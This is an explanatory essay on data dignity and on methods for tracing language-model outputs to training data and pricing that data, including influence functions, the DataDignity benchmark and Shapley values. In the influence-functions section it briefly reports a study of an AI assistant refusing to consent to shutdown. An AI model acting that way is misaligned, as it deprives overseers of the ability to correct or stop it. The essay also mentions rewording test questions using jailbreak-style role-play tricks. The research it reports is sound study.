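# RadicalxChange, Jaron Lanier and data dignity for AI training data

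## Data dignity and the claim that AI is made of people

Data dignity is the view that people deserve credit for the data they produce, a say in how others use it and, in some versions, payment for it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist E. Glen Weyl developed the idea in the 2010s with social media and search engines in mind. Companies offered those services for free and made money from what users typed, posted and clicked. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers build from enormous quantities of human writing.

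Lanier helped found the field of virtual reality in the 1980s and has worked at Microsoft since 2006, according to UnHerd, a British online magazine that interviewed him in May 2023. Weyl also works at Microsoft, where he leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory, according to Microsoft Research's page *E. Glen Weyl*. In 2018 he founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, a nonprofit that grew out of *Radical Markets*, the book he wrote with the legal scholar Eric Posner. RadicalxChange designs and tests new methods of voting, funding and ownership, and part of its work concerns bargaining over data.

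Both men are therefore paid by a company that sells AI and that would presumably have to pay if their proposal succeeded. Lanier's title, Prime Unifying Scientist in the Office of the Chief Technology Officer, abbreviates to OCTOPUS, a joke about his interest in cephalopods. He told UnHerd that he and Microsoft have an agreement that gives him something like academic freedom. He says what he thinks and makes clear that he does not speak for the company. In *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*, a StarTalk podcast interview transcribed by Pangambam (2026), he said that the agreement even encourages him to criticize his employer. The agreement does not commit Microsoft to any of his proposals.

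The argument over data starts from how developers make a language model. They begin with a network of adjustable numbers, run trillions of words of text through it, and adjust the numbers so that it better predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The text comes from web pages, books, forums, Wikipedia, computer code and news archives. Developers license some of it and copy a great deal more without a license. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Sense of sentience*, writes that a corporation "steals or buys" the data. Paid workers then write and rate sample answers, which steers the model toward polite and safe ones. Many developers also train the model on problems with checkable answers, reinforcing whatever worked. Each source changes the numbers slightly, and the finished model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in training, but it keeps no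 labeled copy of its sources.

### From free music to language models

Lanier made the economic case in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, Marie Boran (2026) summarizes the book as arguing that the economics of the internet would make a few technology companies extraordinarily rich and hollow out everyone else. Lanier blames a choice by the early internet's builders, which the online magazine Merion West traces to the maxim "information wants to be free." His usual example is music. He told UnHerd that he had objected to the free-copying movement from the start, because listeners no longer needed to know who the musician was and musicians lost their bargaining power as a result. Streaming services then built a business on promoting the platform over the musician. Lanier says people must not repeat this mistake with AI.

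Lanier and Weyl turned the complaint into a proposal in September 2018, in Harvard Business Review. *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* criticized the funding of free services through targeted advertising and the surveillance that feeds it. They wanted to replace this model with "a true market economy coupled with a diverse, open society online," a passage quoted in The Ethical Tech Project's *Data Dignity*. Balwit (2020), in *Data Dignity*, a RadicalxChange podcast interview with Lanier, describes the idea as paying people more often for the value they create online, where they now barter away their efforts and data. The foundation had already taken up the idea by then. RadicalxChange's publications list shows sessions on data dignity in law, property and health care in 2019, and a legislative proposal called the Data Freedom Act, which the foundation dates to 2019 in one place and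 2020 in another.

"Data dignity" has never had one fixed meaning. The Ethical Tech Project, a separate group, defines it as a company's duty to use data responsibly, which includes letting people negotiate over when, how and where the company uses data. RadicalxChange's *MyData Award 2025* (2025) puts "democratic collective bargaining power" at the core of the idea. Lanier talks mostly about credit and pay for identifiable people.

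All of these ideas differ from privacy, which concerns what others may learn about a person. A novelist chooses to publish, so reading her book does not invade her privacy, but data dignity still gives her a claim when a developer trains a model on it. These ideas also differ from copyright, which protects the expression in a particular work and often belongs to a publisher. Copyright does not cover facts, methods or style, so a forum post that explains how to fix a common software bug may be worth little as copyrighted text but a lot as training data. RadicalxChange says it prefers collective structures to more copyright rules or individual licensing deals.

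Data as labor is closer to data dignity. In *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl proposed treating the production of data as work. CAS SEE, a research center at the University of Rijeka that hosted a talk by Weyl, describes the scheme as compensation for data plus the right to bargain together for a fair "data wage." Data as labor is about income, while data dignity also covers credit and a say, which someone might reasonably want even from a model that earns no money.

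### The argument of "There Is No A.I."

Lanier applied these ideas to language models in "There Is No A.I.," a *New Yorker* essay that his website dates to April 20, 2023. He has restated the argument many times since. The account below is based on those restatements, mainly three: the UnHerd interview; USC Annenberg's undated article *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*; and a September 2023 lecture at Berkeley, which UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarizes.

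The argument begins with the claim that a model recombines human work, which Lanier explains in three steps in the Annenberg article. Enough statistical measurements can distinguish a cat picture from a dog picture. Developers scale that up until one giant network can classify nearly everything in its training data. Then they run the classifier backwards. They start from random visual noise, change it at random, keep a change if the result looks slightly more like a cat, and repeat. Because a user can ask for several qualities at once, the same process can produce a watercolor of a cat with a parachute playing a mandolin, which requires finding how a parachute would fit a cat. Lanier concludes that people made the data and the model "simply finds hidden correspondences in what people did." His sketch is loose even for image generators, which learn which way to adjust the noise instead of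 trying random changes. It fits language models less well, since they write by predicting one word after another.

One can describe an AI system as a new entity or as a collaboration among the people whose work went into it, and Lanier holds that the two descriptions are "equivalent from a strict technical point of view." In Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a podcast he recorded with Weyl in late 2025, he compares the choice to a figure-ground picture, which shows either of two things depending on how the viewer looks at it. He traces the first description to Marvin Minsky, an early leader of AI research and Lanier's mentor, who thought of the computer as a being in the making. He traces the second to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought of computers as parts of a web of devices that measure the world and one another, with people inside the web. On Wiener's view, Lanier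 says, a chatbot is something like Wikipedia with a lot of statistics added.

If the facts cannot settle which description to use, the choice has to depend on the consequences. Lanier argues that people who think they face a creature can only plead with it, like characters in stories about genies, and may get a twisted version of what they ask for, whereas people who think they face a collaboration can ask who contributed what. When a chatbot turns strange in conversation, he told UnHerd, the right explanation would be that "the bot was, at that point, parodying something from a soap opera," or from fan fiction. Engineers who know this can act on it, and the Annenberg article proposes ways to switch off the influence of malicious, incompetent or useless sources. In the Berkeley lecture, Lanier developed this into a proposal to calculate provenance, meaning to estimate how much particular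 inputs influenced a given result.

Lanier's soap-opera example is hypothetical, though. To explain a real conversation this way, an engineer would have to show that soap-opera scripts were in the training data and that they shaped the reply more than millions of other texts did. Lanier showed neither for any actual chatbot. His example illustrates the form an explanation would take, but whether anyone can produce one is a technical question about training data attribution.

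The last part of Lanier's argument concerns credit and payment. He reasons that if contributors explain what a model does, then concealing them does damage, and the remedy is to name them. He points to hip-hop, where one musician supplies the beat and another the sample, and neither is lost in the mash-up as long as someone acknowledges them. In the second part of the Beauty at Work conversation, he gives the much older example of the Talmud, which gives each generation of commentators its own place on the page, even though merging the voices would have saved costly writing material. Lanier would apply payment more narrowly than credit. He told UnHerd that when an AI's output is "really valuable," the people whose contributions "were particularly important" should get paid, which, read literally, leaves out most contributors to most answers.

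### Is the new description only a comfort?

Florence Read, who conducted the UnHerd interview, asked whether this was a "self-comforting" way to talk about a technology that people may not control. Lanier replied that his description is the uncomfortable one, because it demands far more from engineers and regulators than they have yet done, while the mystical version lets everyone sit back in awe. He compared the case to the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-correction software figured in two fatal crashes. He blamed how the company sold and documented the system and trained pilots, and he expects the danger in AI to come likewise from what surrounds the model. He had declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it still treated the technology as an alien.

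That answers the charge of comfort but does less to answer the charge of powerlessness. A demanding program gives control only if it works, and the central part of Lanier's program is tracing outputs to people. His other evidence is thin. He says he tells Microsoft's customers to ask a model what has worked for other people rather than treat it as an oracle, and that they get clearer answers, but he cites no measurements. He also told UnHerd that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he mostly agreed with the essay. An AI company can evidently accept the description as long as it doesn't have to pay anyone as a result.

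### Mash-ups and machine proofs

In 2023 Lanier went further than the claim that two descriptions fit equally well. He told UnHerd that models are "giant mash-ups of human creations" and do not represent ideas: "there's no actual representation inside there." This claim about how models work is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, since if it were true, the entity description would be wrong and there would be no pragmatic choice to make. But it supports his argument about transparency. He said that nobody knows what an idea is, so nobody can make a model transparent by showing its ideas, and the only thing left to show is the people behind it.

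Mathematical work from 2026 casts doubt on the mash-up half of the claim. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that anyone can check it very quickly and that brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. That is hard to reconcile with the Annenberg article's description of models reaching their answers by "random stabs". In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimization problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, said the construction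 in the proof was completely new. OpenAI supplied a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows and so would reject a text that merely resembled earlier proofs.

A defender of the mash-up view can point out that the proofs still combine definitions and techniques that people invented, but so do nearly all proofs by human mathematicians. If recombination includes completely new constructions, it describes all of mathematics and no longer distinguishes a model from a mathematician. Lanier has moved some way toward this view. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 lecture he allowed that AI could lead to new scientific theories, though he still described the technology as "doing statistics on word order and distance."

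The claim that models contain no representations has held up less well. Some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network as it runs, now translate that activity into readable text. Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such translation is proving workable and that the company already builds monitors on it. He also concedes that a complete account of a model's workings has proved difficult and that the tools are not reliable enough to serve as the main safeguard. Still, if researchers can read part of what a model is tracking, then something inside it stands for something, which is all that "representation" has to mean here. Lanier could still argue that none of this amounts to meaning as people experience it. He may be right, and no experiment on a network would show otherwise, but his argument about transparency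 needed the stronger claim that models contain no representations at all. Engineers now have a second way to explain a strange reply, which is to look at what the model was representing when it produced the reply. Naming the soap opera would tell them where the model picked up the manner, but perhaps not why it used that manner in this conversation.

### What the claim for credit needs

The case for credit withstands these objections to the mash-up claim because it rests only on the premise that the model depends on human work, which nobody in the dispute denies. A model learns its fluency and the mathematical language of its proofs from people's texts. Training by practice on checkable problems complicates this, since the model generates much of that material itself. But developers start the practice with a model that has already learned from human writing, and people devised the problems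 and the checkers.

When Lanier restated his argument in 2026, he relied on this weaker premise. At Brown he pointed to scientists' habit of citing one another, saying, "We don't erase each other." Without that chain, he said, people lose their hold on a shared reality. Citation suits his purpose because it doesn't imply that the new paper is a collage. For example, a mathematician can cite a lemma and then prove something that its author never imagined.

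In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model. The dispute is over whose work lay behind the proof, not whether the proof is a mash-up, and a sound record of provenance would settle it.

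It is harder to justify payment from the same premise. Mathematicians don't pay the author of a lemma they cite, and writers don't owe a share of their royalties to the earlier writers they depend on. In her 2025 post, Bryson describes a chatbot as an interface onto "a giant library of human culture," which is very close to Lanier's picture, but she uses it to warn users about handing their agency to a corporation and makes no claim on behalf of the authors in the library.

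Lanier therefore needs a further reason, and he has offered two. First, he thinks that a universal basic income would be unstable and that people could earn a living from what they contribute to AI, in kinds of creative work that do not yet exist, according to Foresight Institute's page for a May 2026 podcast, *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*. Second, in the Beauty at Work conversation, he criticizes the belief that developers already have all the data they need, because it assumes that people will invent nothing new worth learning from. If he is right, developers who want future data have a motive to pay for it. That motive looks weakest in mathematics and programming, where a model can practice against an automatic checker, and stronger in news, where a model cannot learn about new events through practice.

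Neither reason settles who should receive the money, and Lanier and Weyl lean different ways on that question. In the same conversation, Weyl says that he puts less weight than Lanier on the human individual and more on diversity, and that he resists AI's pull toward a single, totalizing system. Lanier answers that technology makes no sense without a beneficiary, and that engineers who lose sight of people end up serving whoever owns the biggest computer. The weaker premise, that AI depends on nearly everyone who ever wrote something down, fits Weyl's emphasis more easily because it implies a debt to a large group. Lanier can turn that debt into payments to particular people only if somebody can show whose work mattered to which answer.

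## Tracing an AI output to the people behind it

Suppose 200 news articles report that a bridge reopened in 2019, and a developer trains a chatbot on all of them. Someone asks the chatbot when the bridge reopened, and it gives the right year. Before anyone can credit a journalist for that answer, they have to decide what it means for the answer to come from a particular article.

The question may be which documents support the fact. All 200 articles do, and an article written after training ended can too. It may instead be which training examples caused the model to give this answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the search for support corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. A third possible question is which pages the chatbot retrieved. Many chatbots search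 the web or a database before they answer, and the operator can log the pages they fetch.

In the bridge example, all 200 articles support the date. If the developer had left one out, the model would have learned the date from the other 199, so by the removal test, no single article caused the answer. If the developer had left out all 200, the model would probably have had to guess. A retrieval log might list just one article because the system opened only one, but that article may have made no difference, since the model could already have learned the date in training. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a model has used information only if its answer would change without it.

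Lanier's proposal depends mostly on causation. In a *New Yorker* passage quoted in TechCrunch's *Microsoft is exploring a way to credit contributors to AI training data* (2025), he wrote that data dignity "would trace the most unique and influential contributors" to a valuable output. If only one reporter had covered the bridge, removing that report would change the answer, but with 200 reports there would be no unique contributor to find.

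### Influence functions

The direct way to find a cause is to remove an article, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for every article in a large training set. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate the result from a single finished model. For the bridge, the calculation goes like this:

1. Measure the model's loss on the question and answer. The loss is low when the model gives "2019" a high probability.
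2. Work out how a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, would raise or lower that loss. This list of slopes is the gradient.
3. Compute the same kind of gradient for one training article, using the model's loss in predicting the article's words. It shows which way training on the article pushes the parameters.
4. Correct for the rest of the training data, which holds some parameters firmly in place and others loosely. The correction uses the Hessian, a table of how the loss curves for every pair of parameters.
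5. Multiply the two gradients together through the corrected table.

The influence of a document $d$ on a query $q$ is roughly $\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(d)$, where $L$ is the loss and $H$ is its Hessian. If the influence is positive, giving the document slightly more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

Steps 3 and 4 require the most computation. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion rows and as many columns, which is too large to store, and a full search needs a gradient for every passage in the training data. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC, a compressed version of the Hessian, to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they could still search only a fraction of the training text.

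The result is also approximate because the formula describes the effect of a tiny change in an article's weight, starting from the finished model, whereas removing the article from the start could change the course of training. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are poor at predicting the effect of actually removing data in neural networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later studies that found the same weakness in language models. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, add that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data are separate experiments, and that an estimate for one does not apply to another.

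Grosse and colleagues produced something close to Lanier's soap-opera explanation when they studied an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the training passage with the highest estimated influence on that reply was science fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. In a much smaller model, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. This is better evidence than Lanier had, but it doesn't show that the novelist caused the refusal. The researchers calculated influence for the model before it was trained as an assistant, and they found that influence usually spreads over many passages.

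The training passages that most influence a model's answer may not state the fact it gives. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, was better at finding passages that stated a fact. Their own influence method was better at finding passages that made the answer more likely, which they tested by training the model for one more step on each passage. Many of those passages only reinforced certain names or kinds of relationship. A payment rule based on influence might therefore reward someone who wrote about something else. Influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained on more text.

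### What repetition does to the trace

In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues tested something very like the 200-article problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on documents containing invented facts, which it could not have learned elsewhere, and varied the number of documents per fact. They then measured what share of the right documents each method put at the top of its ranking. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, that share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a widely used method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

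Yu and colleagues blame two features of the standard calculation. First, it averages over a whole document, which dilutes the signal from the few words that state the fact. Second, the usual gradient for a word shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. The signal therefore weakens as the model learns a fact better, and at $p = 0.99$ only a hundredth of it is left.

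The researchers fixed both problems by switching to a loss without the $1-p$ factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact plus decoys, this raised a simple method's score from 0.01 to a perfect 1.00. They also tried the new loss on an existing benchmark, where they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the largest removals, the drop in factual accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both fixes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is causal evidence, because removing the documents made the answers worse. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) had found something similar with planted errors in *DATE-LM*. After they removed the ten top-ranked examples for each altered fact and retrained, the model repeated the errors less often. However, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model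 Pretraining* (2026) sums up DATE-LM as finding that the best method depends on the task.

A perfect score in these tests identifies all 50 documents but doesn't show how much each one contributed. Matlin and colleagues warn that individual scores do not add up to the effect of a group. In the bridge example, removing any one of the 200 articles has almost no effect, and those effects sum to nearly zero, yet removing all 200 erases the answer. Tracing could at best establish that these publishers jointly taught the model the date. Dividing the credit among them requires another rule, such as Shapley values, which belong to data valuation.

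### DataDignity

In May 2026, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, all at Microsoft, published *DataDignity*, which sets up a test called pinpoint provenance for methods of tracing answers to documents. Given a question, a model's answer and a collection of documents, a method has to rank the documents by how likely they are to support the answer.

The researchers had AI models write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They then further trained nine open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles. For each article they wrote five short questions, which they kept out of the training data. Since the facts were fictional, a model that answered correctly had almost certainly learned the answer from FakeWiki.

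To stop methods from succeeding by matching words, they added paraphrases of each article and versions that hid its facts inside an article on an unrelated subject. Finding any of these counted as finding the source. They also added "anti-documents," which keep an article's topic and most of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. A method that matches topics will wrongly rank these highly. They also reworded the questions in four ways, borrowing from the tricks people use to get around chatbots' safety rules.

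Their best method was a small neural network, the scoring model, which converts answers and documents into lists of numbers. The researchers trained it to place an answer close to its true source and far from lookalikes, including the anti-documents. They used answers covering 80% of the articles for training and tested the model on answers covering the rest.

They report Recall@10, the percentage of questions for which at least one correct version of the source appears among the ten top-ranked documents. The scoring model raised the average from 37.3 to 52.2 and won 41 of 45 comparisons, one for each pairing of a model with a type of prompt. The opponent in each was the best of eleven existing search methods. (Microsoft's own page for *DataDignity* has a different abstract, with seven existing methods and a starting figure of 35.0.)

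| Type of prompt | Best existing method | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Key words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Question inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Question surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect question | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

A second method, SteerFuse, combined text matching with signals from inside the model. It averaged 42.3, only 2.0 points higher than the better of its two parts alone.

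Despite its subtitle, "Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models," the paper looks for articles that support an output rather than articles that caused it. Li and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they know the articles were in the training data, but they never remove an article to see what changes. They write that a high ranking is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation." They call such systems aids to auditing because the output is a short list for a person to check. If nine of ten documents are irrelevant, the auditor loses only a few minutes.

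Automatic payments would need greater accuracy than this. On average, nearly half of the lists contain no correct source. Even when the test records a success, splitting a payment equally among the ten documents could send up to nine-tenths of the money to the wrong recipients. Paying only for the top-ranked document would also be unreliable. For Qwen3-8B, one of the largest models tested, that document was correct for 59.5% of plain questions and 11.8% of indirect ones.

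Tracing would also be harder with real training data. FakeWiki has only thousands of articles, while Chang and colleagues searched hundreds of millions of passages, and the scoring model learned from answers whose sources the researchers already knew. Above all, each fact in FakeWiki has one origin, and every faithful rewrite counts as the same source. The 200 bridge articles belong to different publishers, but a test like this would count finding any one of them as a success. A more plausible use is for a large, disputed claim over a fact that only one outlet reported, where a person can check the candidates before anyone is paid.

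### Microsoft's other provenance projects

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a Microsoft advertisement for a summer internship in "training-time provenance," a project that reportedly involved Lanier. The advertisement, *Research Intern Training Time Provenance (Data Dignity)*, describes an attempt to show that developers can train language models so that the influence of particular data on an output can be "efficiently and usefully estimated." Interns would train small models with new methods that preserve provenance. In a fuller copy of the advertisement, Microsoft said it wanted to detect dangerous requests by seeing which sources they draw on, and to offer recognition "and potentially pay" to people who contribute valuable data. ITdaily's *Microsoft Aims to Acknowledge Relevant AI Training Data in Responses* cautioned at the time that the project might not lead to a workable solution.

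In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way and did the tracing afterwards, so the paper does not show whether provenance can be tracked during training.

The similarly named *Project Provenance*, which Microsoft Research described on its website in April 2026, studies how people understand signals about the origin and editing history of digital media, such as whether a picture is synthetic. Its page offers emblems for labeling work as human-made or made with AI, but does not cover tracing a chatbot's answers to training data. Microsoft's sales staff use "provenance" to describe the training data as a whole. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch*, the company promoted its new MAI models in June 2026 by promising business customers that this data had a clean lineage. Verifying every license in the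 data would still not show a customer which article contributed to an answer.

### Keeping sources separate from the start

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, thinks it is too late to start tracing after training. Its paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* illustrates the problem with arithmetic. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 make 7, so the 7 alone doesn't reveal which numbers were added. Training similarly adds the effects of many examples into the same parameters. Writing 1 and 6 side by side instead of adding them preserves both numbers.

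OpenMined proposes to build models on the second pattern. A shared core would hold what nearly all text has in common, such as grammar and logic, which nobody owns. Knowledge specific to a source would stay in separate sections or outside databases, which the model would draw on as it answers. Data owners could then decide which answers to support, and users could choose which sources to rely on. OpenMined calls this attribution-based control. It expects owners to release far more data under these terms, because they must now either hand over a copy that can be put to any future use or refuse.

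OpenMined cites RETRO as evidence that separation need not ruin performance. RETRO looks up text in an external database, and it matched GPT-3 with about 1/25 as many parameters. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and OpenMined offers no test at the scale of current models. It also concedes that its main assumptions still need testing, including that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge.

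The bridge example shows a problem with that separation. OpenMined suggests sorting knowledge with differential privacy, a technique that suppresses information found in only a few sources and keeps information found in many. But it also lists the capital of France as source-specific knowledge, though many documents state it. A filter based on frequency would put that fact in the shared core. It might well put the bridge's reopening date there too, and then none of the 200 publishers could claim it.

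If the date stayed outside the core, the system would have to fetch it, and the operator could base payment on a record of each retrieval, much as a streaming service counts plays. That record would be a firmer basis for payment than any estimate of influence. But the money would go to the publisher whose article the search system happened to rank first, and the other 199 that reported the same fact would get nothing.

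## Working out what training data is worth

Knowing which sources shaped a model is not enough to divide its value among them, because sources overlap. Suppose a developer has two archives, A and B. A model trained on A alone would be worth 60, one trained on B alone 50, and one trained on both 70.

The developer might pay each archive for what it adds when the other is already there. A adds 20 (70 minus 50) and B adds 10 (70 minus 60). Those payments total 30, so neither archive gets the other 40, although there would be no model without them. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this by averaging what each archive adds over every order in which the archives could have arrived.

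| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 10 |
| B, then A | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 40 | 30 |

The payments now add up to 70. For $n$ sources, the share of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs through all the possible orders, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of sources that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the worth of a model trained on a given set.

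*Data Shapley* (2019) applied the rule to machine learning and gave patients who supply medical data as one example of people who might deserve payment. The rule also solves the puzzle of the 200 articles about the bridge. Only the first article in any order adds value, and each article comes first in 1/200 of the possible orders, so each publisher gets 1/200 of the fact's value. A publisher that posted its story twice would get 2/201, so the rule needs some defense against copies. The result also depends on the learning algorithm and the measure of performance, so the same archive can be worth a lot to one model and little to another.

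An exact answer takes too much computing because it requires the worth of every combination of sources, and each combination requires training another model. There are $2^n$ combinations of $n$ sources, so twenty sources have about a million and the 200 bridge articles have about $10^{60}$. Researchers instead sample some of the combinations and use methods that take less computing than full training, but they are still a long way from pricing the web. Even in what it calls a smoke test, with 12 training examples and 6 validation examples per subject, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) compares seven other pricing signals with an estimated Shapley value rather than an exact one.

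### Pricing kinds of data instead of documents

In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* (2026), Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez proposed pricing kinds of data instead of individual documents. They point out that developers already produce two useful sets of figures whenever they train a model. Scaling laws, which predict performance from the amounts of data and computing, help to estimate how much of the model's value is due to data. The data mixture, meaning the proportions in which the developer combines different kinds of data, is then used to divide that value among the kinds.

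Suppose a model is worth $1 billion and scaling laws imply that 20% of that value, or $200 million, comes from data. A group of writers that supplied 5% of the training data would receive $10 million. Split equally among its 100,000 members, that is $100 each.

The 20% is the hardest of these figures to get. A typical scaling law has the form

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

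where $L$ is the model's loss, $N$ its number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training data. Developers fit the other constants to a series of smaller training runs. If $\beta$ is 0.3, doubling the data shrinks the last term by about 19%. That is a fact about prediction errors, and Weyl and Castro Fernandez rely on economic theory to turn it into a share of value.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, for research inputs in general, a standard result that could link data's share of spending to its effect on a model's value. If a firm chooses its inputs to minimize cost, and 1% more of every input yields 1% more output, then each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. A 20% share for data would mean that 1% more data makes the model 0.2% more valuable. But developers paid nothing for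 much of their data, so its share of their spending is a poor guide to its elasticity, which they would have to measure by experiment.

The condition about 1% more of everything, which economists call constant returns to scale, makes the payments add up. Without it, paying each input for its last addition can leave money over, as it did with the two archives. Shapley's rule solves that problem by averaging, whereas this result assumes the problem doesn't arise. The assumption is harmless in the research case because "research output" is an index that economists can rescale as they like, but they can't rescale dollars. The developer also has to translate loss into earnings, and a small drop in loss may make a product sell or may go unnoticed by customers. I expect two honest economists would get quite different percentages from the same training runs.

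### Do mixture weights measure value?

Weyl and Castro Fernandez read the mixture as a set of relative prices. If a developer gives quality journalism more weight than social media comments, they say, the weights measure how much more valuable journalism is. But developers choose the weights that give the lowest loss on a chosen target, with the model size and the amount of training text fixed, as *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the task. A developer that switches its target from general conversation to programming will give more weight to code, and the poets' share will fall even though their poems haven't changed.

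There is still a good argument for using the weights. At the best mixture, moving a little training time from one source to another gains nothing, so the last bit of time spent on each source is equally useful. A source with 5% of the training time then accounts for 5% of what the data contributes, at least at the margin.

But this measures the value of training time spent on a source, which can differ from the value of having the source. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* finds that developers can usefully repeat scarce text 15 to 20 times during training, though each repetition is worth less than the one before. A model might read a small collection of medical notes 15 times and only part of a huge collection of social media comments, with each source making up 5% of the mixture. Another medical note would give the model something new to read in place of a fifteenth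 reading of an old one, while another comment would add almost nothing. The equal weights don't reflect this difference, but prices should, so that people can use them to decide what to write next.

One kind of data can also make another more useful. Hamidieh (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated these effects and used them to predict good and bad mixtures. Models trained on those mixtures ranked as predicted. If news reports help a model learn more from encyclopedias, the weights alone do not show which of the two should get credit for the gain. Shapley's rule would be more practical here than it is for documents, since a dozen broad kinds of data have only 4,096 combinations, and a developer could train small models on a sample of them.

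Payment would also give developers a reason to change the mixture weights. Near the best mixture, slightly cutting a source's weight hardly affects performance, but it reduces the payment for that source in proportion. In the invented example, the developer would save $2 million by cutting the writers' share of training time from 5% to 4% and using that time for text that nobody has a claim on, such as text the developer generated. The incentive is strongest where two sources are close substitutes, like two news archives covering the same events. Nobody seems to have tested how far a developer could cut a source's weight before the model got noticeably worse.

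Outsiders would struggle to catch this. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) reports that most developers disclose the size of their training data but not its contents. An auditor with access to the training records could confirm the weights, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer had cut a source to improve the model or to save money.

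### Sag's case against licensing

The legal scholar Matthew Sag doubts that any payment scheme can cover the data that leading models need. In *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae*, he writes that the licensing deals in the news cover only "a tiny fraction" of it. Sag (2025) explains in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that one book or post adds approximately nothing to a model trained on trillions of words, so negotiating over it costs more than it is worth. A developer can sensibly bargain only with owners of large collections, but those collections don't contain enough text. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that Meta used to train Llama 3. Even then, the text would lack the variety that a general model needs.

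The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), a collecting society, sells blanket licenses for music and distributes the money according to what gets played. It pays members only once they have earned at least $100, or $1 if they use direct deposit. Sag argues that a similar society for language models would have no equivalent of play records, because nobody can reliably trace which works shaped an output. It would have to split its money equally among everyone who ever posted anything, the shares would be too small to send, and only large rightsholders would get paid. He compares the result to a tax, or to the sale of indulgences.

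Sag is right about single works, but that doesn't mean their authors are owed nothing. Each of the 200 bridge articles also adds nothing once the others are included, yet Shapley's rule still gives each a share. The mixture method addresses his point about tracing more directly, because it needs no record of which work shaped which answer. A society could pay a group of journalists according to their weight in the mixture, without having to treat a news report like a casual post.

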